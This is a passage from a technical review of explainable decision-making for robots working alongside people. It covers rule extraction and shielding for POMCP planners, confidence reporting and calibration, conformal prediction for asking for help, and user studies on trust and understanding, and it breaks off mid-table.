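The rule failed on 33 of 3,500 decisions, and the method flagged four of those. In the worst one, the robot drove at top speed when it considered the three levels of obstruction almost equally likely. Mazzi and colleagues judged the flagged decisions by hand and chose the cutoff after looking at records of the same task. The test therefore shows that the method can find strange decisions, but not how many it misses.

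The flags also depend on how much data the solver has. One flagged decision was to drive at top speed when the probability that the segment was clear was 0.678. With a smaller record of 350 decisions, the solver's value in the third condition was 0.714 instead of 0.838, and an identical decision was too close to the rule to be flagged as unexpected.

### From describing the robot to constraining it

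A fitted rule is a post-hoc explanation, so it doesn't prevent the planner from choosing actions that violate it. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) uses the rules as a shield. Before each search, the shield removes any action whose rule the current belief does not satisfy, unless the belief comes very close to satisfying it. POMCP then chooses among the remaining actions.

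In the tiger problem, the worst-configured planner averaged −4.17 without the shield and 3.70 with it, matching a correctly configured planner. The solver had fitted the shield's thresholds to the faulty planner's decisions, so the expert's template was enough to filter out the mistakes. In the driving task, a shield for top speed raised the average return of a correctly configured planner from 24.7 to 26.0 while changing only 7 of 3,500 decisions. With the worst configuration, the improvement wasn't statistically significant, because the planner also made many mistakes at low and medium speeds, which the shield didn't cover.

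A shield makes the rule much more dependable for a teammate, because it prevents the robot from driving at top speed unless the robot is about 91% sure of a clear path or meets one of the other conditions. A worker who knows this doesn't have to wonder whether the rule is a good summary. The rule still doesn't determine what the robot will do, since the robot may choose a lower speed even when top speed is allowed.

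### Learning the rules without a template

To write a template, an expert needs a good guess about the form of the rule. *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP* (Mazzi, Meli and colleagues, 2023) and *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, Castellini and Farinelli, 2024) require only a vocabulary from the expert. Both use inductive logic programming, which searches for a short set of logical rules that fits as many examples as possible.

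One of their test problems is rocksample, in which a robot on a grid collects rocks. A valuable rock earns 10 points and a worthless one costs 10. The robot can check a rock from a distance, but the check is less accurate from farther away. The vocabulary includes the distance to a rock and the probability that it is valuable. Meli and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of POMCP, kept the 492 with above-average returns, and obtained a full set of rules in about six minutes. Three of them deal with checking and collecting:

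- Check the target rock if the probability that it is valuable is 50% or less.
- Check the rock at the robot's own position if that probability is 80% or less.
- Collect the target rock if the robot is on it and the probability is 90% or more.

These are easy to read, and they fit common sense. Others are odd. One of the rules for leaving the grid applies when the robot has collected at least a quarter of the rocks and an uncollected one is 5 to 8 cells away, but not when it is 9 cells away. The numbers probably reflect the training runs more than any reason for leaving. (A later section covers how well people can check formal rules.)

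The rules serve as hints to the planner, POMCP, which tries the suggested actions more often but can still choose others. With the hints, POMCP needed about 1,000 simulations per decision to do as well as it had with about 33,000 without them, which cut the time per decision from about 1 second to 0.1. On a larger grid with 20 rocks, the hints raised the average return from 9.8 to 14.0. A hand-written heuristic reached 16.3, partly because it could limit how often the robot checked the same rock. The learned rules can't express such a limit because they refer only to the present belief, not past actions.

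In pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the player can't see the whole maze, the learned rule was to move in any direction that has no wall and at most a 50% probability of a ghost within six cells. The rule doesn't take food into account, although the goal of the game is to eat it. Adding the rule to POMCP made no significant difference to its score.

Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time*, accounted for time by learning separate rules for starting an action and for continuing it. In rocksample, for instance, one condition for starting to move north toward a rock is a probability above 60% that the rock is valuable, but the robot can continue with a probability above 50%. This distinction could help a teammate see that a small drop in confidence needn't make the robot turn around. Their pocman rule also includes food,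 suggesting directions with a ghost probability below 80% and a food probability above 40%.

The new movement rules for rocksample covered between 83% and 99% of the examples, compared with 57% to 73% for the earlier ones. But a rule with high coverage can still be a poor explanation. The rule with 99% coverage suggests moving west to a neighboring rock if the probability that the rock is valuable is below 90%, so it applies even to rocks that are almost certainly worthless. Returns with the new rules were similar to those with the old ones in rocksample, and results were mixed in pocman. Veronese and colleagues leave tests on robots for later work.

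### Inferring the beliefs as well as the rule

All of these belief rules require a record of the robot's beliefs. POMCP's particles provide one, but recurrent neural networks and people do not. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2021) present Interpole, a method that infers the beliefs and the rule together. They designed it to study clinicians' decisions, not robots'.

Interpole needs a short list of hidden states and a record of observations and actions. From these it estimates how the decision-maker updates beliefs, meaning the T, O and starting belief that the person appears to use. It also gives each action a reference point μₐ among the possible beliefs. The closer the current belief b is to that point, the more likely the action:

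π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²) / Σ exp(−η‖b − μₐ′‖²)

The sum runs over all actions a′, and a larger η makes the change from one action to another more abrupt. The boundary between two actions lies halfway between their reference points. Suppose a robot tracks only the probability that the worker needs the sandpaper next, and the reference points are 0.95 for fetching it and 0.65 for looking at the bench. The more likely action then changes at 0.8. If η is 20, a robot with a belief of 0.9 fetches the sandpaper about 92% of the time.

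The estimated T and O don't have to match the real world, which matters when the decision-maker is mistaken. In one simulation, a doctor overestimated the reliability of a test and declared patients healthy after two negative results. Interpole correctly found that the doctor was waiting for about 90% confidence. Another method first estimated how reliable the test really was, and so concluded that the doctor was satisfied with about 70%. Both accounts fit the doctor's behavior, but they differ on what would happen if someone corrected the mistake. A doctor who wants 90% would start asking for more tests, while one who is satisfied with 70% would carry on as before.

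Hüyük and colleagues also applied Interpole to the records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The hidden states were normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, and the decision at each visit was whether to order an MRI scan. With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle, so a patient's history is a path from one region to another. By this analysis, 6.5% of patients had a late scan, immediately after which the doctor was almost certain that they had deteriorated. About 19% of scans seemed unnecessary, because no possible result would have changed the doctor's belief much.

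These percentages depend on a model that predicted the doctors' decisions only modestly well. It scored 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A recurrent network trained only to imitate the doctors scored 0.61, so the readable model was almost as accurate, but neither came close to explaining most of the doctors' decisions.

Nine clinicians from four countries reviewed the results. All nine preferred the path of beliefs to a plain list of observations and actions, and seven preferred the decision boundaries to a description of the doctor's goals as a reward function. The survey measured preference and didn't test whether Interpole helped the clinicians predict decisions more accurately.

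### Choosing between them

| Method | What someone must supply | What it shows about uncertainty | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah's descriptions | Predicates with phrases, and a log of states and actions | Nothing, unless a predicate refers to the belief | Reasons outside the logged state |
| Mazzi and colleagues' templates | The form of the rule, and a log of beliefs and actions | The probability at which an action becomes acceptable | How the robot reached its belief, and why the threshold is where it is |
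| Hüyük and colleagues' Interpole | A short list of states, and a log of observations and actions | How observations change the belief, and where the action changes | The rewards behind the boundaries |

A template is probably the best starting point for the tool robot. The planner already has a belief to record, so there is no need to infer one, and a worker can remember a single threshold. Interpole would be more useful for a robot that runs on a recurrent network or needs to estimate what its human partner believes, although Hüyük and colleagues tested neither use. There is also no equally readable version of Interpole's triangle for six tool orders, because a belief over them has five independent numbers.

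A template for the tool robot would need to include more than the probability of the next tool. A one-third chance for each tool can reflect either model uncertainty or outcome uncertainty, and the robot may have good reason to act differently in the two cases. A rule based only on that probability treats both cases the same, so the robot's decisions in one of them would be marked as unexpected even if the planner had made no mistake. The expert could avoid this by adding a second threshold for how much the robot's models of the worker disagree.

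## Telling a teammate what the robot believes and how sure it is

A worker needs to know the current probability to use a rule such as "fetch only the sandpaper when its probability is at least 0.93." The robot can estimate this probability from its particles, but engineers have to decide which part of its belief the robot should report and when.

### Choosing what to report

Suppose the tool robot gives the sandpaper a 60% chance of being needed next, the tape measure 30% and the clamp 10%. It could report any of the following:

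- The most likely state: "You need the sandpaper next."
- Its probability: "I'm 60% sure that you need the sandpaper next."
- The alternatives: "You need the sandpaper next, or possibly the tape measure."
- The effect on its next action: "I'm bringing the sandpaper and the tape measure, because you may need either."

If the robot reports only the state it considers most likely, the worker can't tell that it is unsure. Adding the probability of 60% shows the doubt, but the worker still doesn't know what the other 40% refers to. If the robot names the alternatives, the worker can settle the question with one word. The robot's next action is the easiest thing for the worker to plan around.

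A display could instead show one number for the robot's overall uncertainty, such as the entropy of its belief in bits. In each row of the table below, the robot assigns 50% probability to each of two possibilities, so the display would show 1 bit for every row.

| Possibilities | Open question | Effect on the next trip |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp, sandpaper, tape measure, or clamp, tape measure, sandpaper | Which tool comes second | None, because the robot needs the clamp either way |
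| Clamp, sandpaper, tape measure, or sandpaper, clamp, tape measure | Which tool comes first | The robot has to guess, ask or bring both |
| Clamp, sandpaper, tape measure, at a fast or a slow pace | How fast the worker is | The robot knows what to bring but not how soon |

Entropy is more useful when the display also shows where it comes from. *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?* (2023) tested an augmented-reality system in an experiment with 24 people. The system directed novice teachers to the parts of the workspace where entropy was highest, so they knew where another demonstration would help.

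Whether a message is worth sending depends on what the recipient will do with it. Jian (2026), in *Where Do You Mean?*, proposes a measure of this for teams of robots, though the full-scale experiments are still under way. If b is the recipient's belief before the message, b′ the belief after it, and Q(b, a) the team's expected return from action a, the value of the message is

max over a of Q(b′, a) − max over a of Q(b, a)

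This formula undervalues bad news. Suppose the worker needs sandpaper and is 90% sure that the robot is bringing it. Waiting will take 1 minute if the robot has it and 8 if it doesn't, while walking to the storeroom takes 3. The worker waits, expecting to lose 1.7 minutes on average. If the robot now reports that it has only the clamp, the worker walks, which takes 3. The formula gives the message a value of −1.3 minutes, although it saved the worker 5. A better measure for a single message compares the new action with the one the recipient would otherwise have taken, judging both by the new belief.

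More precise wording isn't always better. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025), in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, give the example of a visitor in a burning building who doesn't know where Conference Room 3 is. A warning that the north half of the building is on fire overstates the danger, but the visitor can act on it more easily than on a warning that names the room. Their algorithm looks for the set of phrases with the lowest total penalty that covers every place where the listener's understanding is wrong, and it penalizes phrases that would also steer the listener away from the best route.

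### A scout that explains its decisions

A POMDP contains much more than a belief that a robot could report. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, wrote sentence templates for six of its parts, which the robot fills in as it works:

| Part of the POMDP | What the robot reports |
|---|---|
| Action | It judges the building safe |
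| Belief | It is 67% confident in that judgment |
| Outcome probabilities | The chance of injury without protective gear is 33% |
| Observation | Its sensors have found traces of chemicals |
| Observation model | Its camera misses gunmen 30% of the time |
| Reward | Gear will protect the person but slow them down |

They tested some of these templates in an online game. A simulated robot scouted eight buildings per mission and told its human teammate whether each was safe. The teammate then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start again. Each participant played three missions with one version of the robot. The reliable robot was always right. The unreliable one had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe.

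Some participants heard only the robot's judgment. Others also heard readings from two sensors (a chemical detector and the camera), from three (those two and a microphone), or the robot's confidence. The analysis covers 202 people. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, a companion paper by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, leaves out the two-sensor groups and covers 140. The averages for the unreliable robot are almost identical in the two papers, so they probably describe the same participants and shouldn't count as two experiments.

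| Robot | Explanation | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Unreliable | Two sensors | 4.28 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43.0% |
| Unreliable | Three sensors | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Unreliable | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Reliable | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
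| Reliable | Three sensors | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |
| Reliable | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |

With the unreliable robot, confidence and three-sensor explanations improved trust, decisions and mission success, but the differences in how often people followed its advice were not statistically significant. With the reliable robot, none of these differences was statistically significant.

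The confidence figure changed which advice people followed. The unreliable robot was wrong 16.7% of the time. If that share held for the decisions people actually made, those who heard no explanation followed about 78% of its correct advice and overrode about 43% of its incorrect advice, while those given the confidence figure followed about 96% and overrode about 72%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by contrast, the fullest display made people catch fewer errors.

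The confidence figure worked because it was lower when the robot was wrong. If the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, the conflict reduced the robot's confidence. A participant could learn to put on the gear whenever the figure fell below, say, 75%. With the two-sensor explanation, even a participant who had worked out that the camera was faulty couldn't tell which of its all-clears to ignore.

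Trust ratings were a poor guide to the robot's ability. When the robots stated their confidence, people trusted the unreliable one about as much as the reliable one (6.15 and 6.18). Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations made the unreliable robot more useful. They find it concerning, though, that people who heard only a confidence figure also reported understanding how the robot made decisions. Those people couldn't have learned from the figure that the camera was broken. The experiment didn't test whether anyone's understanding was correct. Wang and colleagues also excluded 18 people for incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations, which may have made those groups look somewhat better than they were.

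People may misread confidence figures, but the evidence that Wang and colleagues review is mixed, and it comes from research on risk communication, not robots. People prefer to receive probabilities as numbers because numbers are accurate, but they use words when telling others. In a study of medical decisions, people did better with percentages such as 67% than with frequencies such as 2 out of 3, yet said they preferred words. Another study found that people gave numbers less weight when they also received anecdotal evidence. A worker who has just seen the robot bring the wrong tool may therefore pay little attention to its stated confidence of 90%.

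### Calibration

A confidence figure also has to be accurate. A robot is calibrated if, for every confidence level p that it states,

P(correct | stated confidence is p) = p

An engineer can check this by grouping the robot's past statements. The following record is invented:

| Stated confidence | Statements | Correct | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
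| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

This robot is overconfident at the higher confidence levels. A common summary is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of statements at each level. Here it is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 15 = 8.75 percentage points. This average doesn't show that the overconfidence occurs at the higher levels, which matters most to a worker because they are most likely to stop checking when the robot reports 95% confidence.

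A robot can also understate its confidence. The reliable scout was never wrong, so any stated confidence below 100% was too low. People followed its advice less often when it stated its confidence (87.8%, compared with 93.4% without an explanation), and every override was a mistake. The difference could be due to chance, but one would expect underconfident messages to have this effect.

To be useful, a confidence figure has to vary with the robot's chance of being right, so calibration alone isn't enough. The unreliable scout was right 83.3% of the time. If it had claimed to be 83.3% confident at every building, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its teammates would have had no way to tell the dangerous buildings from the safe ones.

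### Asking for help when several options remain

A robot can use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help, even if its probabilities aren't calibrated. The method returns a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that a higher rate usually requires a larger set.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this to robots that plan with a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Such models can be confidently wrong, and human instructions can be ambiguous. Someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method has four steps:

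1. Engineers collect N example tasks and record the model's confidence in the correct option for each.
2. They give each example a score of 1 minus that confidence, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε and find the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This score is called q.
4. In a new task, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a confidence of at least 1 − q. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

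Suppose the tool robot has nine past jobs in which its confidence in the correct tool was 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. Each job's score is 1 minus that confidence. With ε = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score is 0.65, so the robot keeps every tool with a confidence of at least 0.35. If it now gives the sandpaper 0.70, the tape measure 0.20 and the clamp 0.10, it keeps only the sandpaper and fetches it. If the confidences are 0.55, 0.38 and 0.07, it asks whether the worker wants the sandpaper or the tape measure. With ε = 0.1, the minimum confidence falls to 0.10, so the robot would also ask in the first case, about all three tools.

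The guarantee is that

P(the correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee holds even when the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Poor calibration leads to larger sets and more questions, but not to more errors. Ren and colleagues reduced the help the robot needed by 10% to 24% compared with other methods.

A job with many steps needs a stricter rule. If each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of success, the whole job would succeed only about 60% of the time. The steps also aren't independent, because each action affects what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole job as one example and score it by the lowest confidence the model gave to the correct option at any step. They use these scores to set a minimum confidence that applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole job. Longer jobs have more steps where confidence in the correct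 option could be low, so the minimum falls, more options pass it, and the robot asks more often.

Later work also considers what the robot can physically do. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether an action is feasible. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that the 2023 method assumed the robot could carry out any plan it chose. Their robot generates several candidate movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes those outcomes in words. A model that handles both images and text then assigns probabilities to the candidates and to an extra option, "none of the above." If one movement remains after the conformal step, the robot makes it. If several options remain, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and learns from the correction. Yuan and colleagues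 report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over similar methods without calibration.

This distinction is useful to a teammate, who can answer "Do you want the clamp or the tape measure?" in a second but has to leave the bench if the robot says "I can't pick up the clamp." *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) has the person propose a set of answers and the AI system refine it over several rounds.

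The guarantee still depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold over months of work with the same person. New jobs have to come from the same distribution as the examples, so the guarantee can fail when the worker changes habits or the workshop gets new tools. It can also fail when a correction changes the robot's policy, because the examples describe the old policy and engineers need new ones. Ren and colleagues' proof also assumes that people answer correctly, which is doubtful when a tired worker is answering the twentieth question of the day.

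The guarantee also does not apply to each person separately. If ten workers have equal numbers of jobs, a robot with an overall error rate of 10% could always be right with nine of them and always wrong with the tenth.

### Showing probabilities in augmented reality

Unlike a question, a display doesn't interrupt the person, who can look at it when they choose. Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2022), in *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness*, tested displays in augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a person's view of the real world. Nineteen people wore headsets and searched a 9 × 5 grid of cardboard boxes for four hidden virtual mines. A virtual drone flew ahead and scanned the boxes with an unreliable sensor. In one round, arrows showed where the drone recommended going. In another, a heatmap colored each square by its probability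 of hiding a mine. In the final round, people saw both the arrows and the heatmap.

The sensor gave a false alarm at 10% of empty squares and missed 1% of mines. If all squares start out equally likely to hold a mine, the probability for each is 4/45, or about 9%. One alarm raises that only to about 49%, and a second alarm at the same square raises it to about 90%. An arrow looks the same in both cases, but the heatmap shows the difference. The heatmap also helps explain why the arrows sometimes sent people back the way they had come, which participants found frustrating when they couldn't see the reason.

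| Display | Average time | Time per move | Average trust rank (3 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 253 s | 8.59 s | 1.32 |
| Heatmap | 297 s | 10.41 s | 2.16 |
| Both | 237 s | 8.74 s | 2.52 |

People finished significantly faster with both displays than with the heatmap alone. But the round with both displays always came last, after participants had practiced twice, so the order may explain some or all of that difference. The comparison between the arrows and the heatmap is fairer because the researchers varied their order. People took about 1.8 seconds longer per move with the heatmap than with the arrows, but trusted the heatmap more.

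The heatmap may also have helped people decide when to ignore the arrows. People who strayed from the advice tended to need more moves when they saw only the arrows, but there was no significant relationship when they saw both displays. Some participants missed changes in the heatmap outside their field of view and asked for an alert, though an alert would interrupt them again.

### When advice needs a reason

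Messages cost attention, and people stop responding to explanations that come too often. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, therefore have the robot justify its advice only when the person is likely to find it surprising. The robot calculates two quantities:

- D is the difference between the return the robot expects from its advice and the return the person expects from their own plan.
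- T is the difference between the two routes. It counts the squares that are on one route but not the other, giving more weight to those near the person.

The value of a justification is

V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

where engineers tune the four weights for the task. The robot gives a justification when V is greater than its cost in time and attention. It can't observe the person's plan, so it assumes that the person still expects the last route it recommended. That is reasonable for someone who has been following the advice but less so for someone who has been ignoring it.

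Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recordings of a treasure-hunting game and rated how useful a justification would be at various moments. Justifications on every turn averaged 2.34 out of 5. Five justifications at regular intervals averaged 2.74, and five timed by the formula averaged 4.16. Timing therefore mattered as well as frequency, although the test was small and the raters weren't playing the game.

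A larger experiment varied the content of the justifications. Ninety-one people each had 60 turns per round to find treasure in a maze while drones recommended routes. When a recommendation changed, some participants saw a comparison of expected results, such as the number of moves to the next treasure on the old and new routes. Others saw the probabilities of finding treasure at the old and new locations, and a third group saw no justification.

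| | Expected results | Probabilities | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
| Time per move when a justification was due | 1.70 s | 2.93 s | 1.85 s |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

Reading the probabilities took attention and added about a second to a decision. People rated drones that showed probabilities as more trustworthy than drones that compared results. But they followed advice more often when it came with a comparison, even though the comparison gave no information about the evidence behind the advice.

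Persuasion helped here because the drones gave good advice. The experiment didn't include bad advice, but Luebbers and colleagues expect that people would have followed that too. The most serious objection to such explanations is that they can increase reliance without making it more appropriate. *Explanation styles for trustworthy autonomous systems* (2023) reports a related problem. When people watched videos of robots carrying out an inspection, some explanations that lacked context left them with misplaced confidence.

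Luebbers and colleagues suggest that a robot compare expected results when it is confident and show probabilities when it isn't. The robot would need to be well calibrated, because an overconfident one would use the comparison, which is more persuasive, for some of its worst advice.

### When the robot has changed

In the treasure hunt, the advice changed because the drones had new information. A robot that keeps learning can also change its policy, which may make an earlier explanation false. A worker who expects the tool robot to bring three tools, as it did last time, may wait for a tool that isn't coming.

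Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people can tell if a change is an improvement. Participants watched an agent collect colored balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected the moves they disagreed with. The system then switched to whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched the corrections. This happened five times. The 280 people in the analysis saw each update in one of four ways:

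- A text notice that the agent had changed, with no choice about accepting it.
- The old and new policies side by side on the board where the person had given feedback.
- The two policies side by side on a random board.
- The two policies side by side on the board where their scores differed most, which the researchers call a salient contrast.

In the group that had to accept every update, only 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 test boards. When an update lowered the average, 72.7% of people who saw the salient contrast correctly preferred the old policy, compared with 42.0% of those who saw the familiar board. The familiar board was better for judging changes on that board alone. When an update had improved the agent there, 89.8% of people who saw the familiar board recognized the improvement, compared with 77.7% of those who saw the salient contrast.

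People in the salient-contrast group ended up with agents that scored an average of 9.77, compared with 8.11 for those who received only a notice. Some of this gap may come from the chance to reject updates, which the notice group didn't have. The salient-contrast group was also the most willing to let the final agent play for them, although only the difference from the random-board group was statistically significant. Satisfaction ratings alone would not give a designer a reason to choose the salient contrast, since people were about equally satisfied with it and the familiar board, and they thought the familiar board showed the effect of their feedback more clearly.

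The system had to score both policies by the person's true preferences to find the most revealing board. The researchers had fixed those preferences in advance, but a workshop robot would have to estimate them, and an error could lead it to choose a misleading example. A single extreme example can also mislead if the new policy is much better in that case but slightly worse everywhere else.

The tool robot could do the same without a score by describing how its behavior has changed: "I used to collect all three tools before coming back. Now I'll come back with two." It could explain that it has learned more about the order in which the worker uses the tools. The worker could then correct the robot if the last job was unusual.

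## What happens when people work with readable policies

When the tool robot announces that it will come back with two tools, the worker may predict its behavior better, like the message, trust the robot more, or finish the job sooner. An explanation can have any one of these effects without the others, so researchers measure them separately. They test understanding by asking people to predict or judge the robot's behavior, measure liking and trust with questionnaires, and measure team performance by a score or finishing time.

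### Predicting what a policy will do

In Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft task, a person built a house while a robot collected and crafted materials. The robot ran on two decision trees, each with four possible outputs. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to select the robot's next action. The researchers explained this policy in two ways. A status message gave the trees' current outputs as short phrases. A fuller display showed both trees and highlighted the path that led to each output.

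In their first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each explanation and ten minutes without any, answering questions every two minutes. Both explanations improved participants' understanding of what the robot could do and what it took into account, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions compared with no explanation. This makes sense because a phrase names only the current action, while a tree also gives the conditions that would lead to a different one.

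Paleja and colleagues designed these trees by hand as stand-ins for learned policies. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) instead studied how decision-tree explanations affect the transparency of a robot that uses reinforcement learning.

A tree differs from a status message in both content and form. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) varied only the form. They wrote one policy for a simulated car on a three-lane highway as a decision tree with three levels of questions, as plain text, as simplified and indented text, and as a program of if-else statements. All four versions described the policy exactly.

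Each of the 231 participants saw one version. They watched short clips of the car and predicted its next few actions, first without the explanation and then with it. They also rated their confidence, which the researchers converted to a number from 0.2 (not confident at all) to 1 (extremely confident). The score was

score = Σ c(after) × δ(after) − Σ c(before) × δ(before)

where c is confidence, δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and each sum runs over four clips. Someone who was wrong and very confident before the explanation (−0.8) and right and moderately confident after it (+0.6) gains 1.4 points on that clip.

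People with the tree correctly predicted an estimated 1.1 or so more of the four clips than people with the plain text, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. On the score that includes confidence, people with the tree averaged 2.5 points more than people with the simplified text, and people with the program averaged 1.4 points more. The tree's advantage over the simplified text was smaller among people with little computer science experience. Only 46 participants reported having any, so the estimate of that difference is based on a fairly small group.

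A team of robots is harder to summarize than a single car, because each robot may see only its own surroundings and act without knowing what the others have finished. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarizes such a team in a Hasse diagram, which shows the order in which tasks must be done. The algorithm goes through each robot's list of completed tasks and draws one node per task. If two robots did a task together, both names go on the same node. It then draws an arrow from each task to the same robot's next task and deletes any arrow whose ordering is already shown by a longer path.

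Suppose robot 1 clears rubble and robot 2 puts out a fire before they lift a beam together. The diagram has arrows from the rubble to the beam and from the fire to the beam, but none between the rubble and the fire, because the robots' records don't show which came first.

In a test with 20 people, Boggess and colleagues compared their summaries with a separate graph for each robot. Participants answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs. The researchers had converted the Hasse diagrams into a table of which robots did which tasks, a list of ordering rules, and the three most frequent plans, and participants saw only these versions. The result therefore suggests that the information in the diagrams is useful, but it provides little evidence about how readable the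 diagrams are.

Another 21 people received written answers to questions about the robots. For instance, the answer to when robots 2 and 4 do task C might be that task A must be complete and that task B may need to be. For all three types of question (when, why not and what next), participants predicted the robots' behavior significantly better with these answers than with answers from an adapted version of Hayes and Shah's method. The adapted method described each robot separately and then merged the results, so it could leave out tasks that depended on other robots. Much of the improvement probably came from supplying those missing facts. In the highway study, by contrast, every version contained the same facts.

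### Checking a formal specification

A person can predict one action from a decision tree by following a single path. Deciding whether a policy is safe is harder because it requires considering every case. Engineers often write safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and many of them argue that people can read these specifications. Their argument is reasonable because each symbol, unlike a weight in a neural network, has a fixed meaning and translates directly into ordinary language, and a whole specification often fits in a few lines.

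Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence for this argument. They found 25 papers published from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were readable or made a system more readable. No paper had tested its claim on anyone other than its own authors.

They then ran their own test with 62 people, using signal temporal logic. In this language, G means "always" and F means "at some point," each within a stated period. A specification for a game of capture the flag might be

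G[0,20](distance to red > 1) ∧ F[0,20](at the flag)

A blue player who follows it stays more than one square away from the red players for 20 steps and reaches the flag within that time. It looks sensible but doesn't guarantee a win, because the player also has to carry the flag home.

Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and decided whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan could meet it and still lose. Each person judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and earned more for correct answers. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

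On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found a winning plan, when the task was to look for a losing one.

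Neither the format nor the complexity of a specification made a significant difference. The English text spelled out every symbol, so unfamiliar notation can't be the whole problem. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 most familiar with them were highly confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Teaching may not solve the problem quickly. In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Average accuracy was higher, at 65%, but this is not evidence that the teaching worked, because the taught groups did not do significantly better than the untaught group.

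People do better when they judge one concrete case at a time. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied researchers and learners who used a related logic. In part of the study, participants judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, but also signs that participants were again weaker on cases that broke the rule. The participants' training and the choice of two answers instead of three may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

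These results are strong evidence that a compact logical form isn't readable in itself. They don't show that experienced auditors would fail, since the participants were new to the task and had only a short introduction. They also don't show that people can't follow a policy tree, which gives one next action, whereas a specification may permit many plans. For the tool robot, the nearest equivalent to a specification would be a set of shield rules such as those of Mazzi and colleagues. A worker could easily check whether one decision obeys a rule about speed, but might well be wrong about whether the rules together prevent every collision.

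### Liking and trust

People often prefer explanations that help them less. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree in the highway task, but made about a quarter fewer correct predictions with it. Siu and colleagues' participants also tended to prefer text, although it made them no more accurate. In the test of team summaries, people answered many more questions correctly with the new method, but rated it higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

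Trust can also change independently of understanding. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a physical robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps, then showed videos of it to 150 students in five groups. One group saw the robot's sequence of actions live on a panel, another saw the forces on its gripper, and a third saw both. A fourth read a text summary, and the fifth had no explanation. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100, then watched new attempts without any explanation and predicted each next action from a list of eight.

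| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
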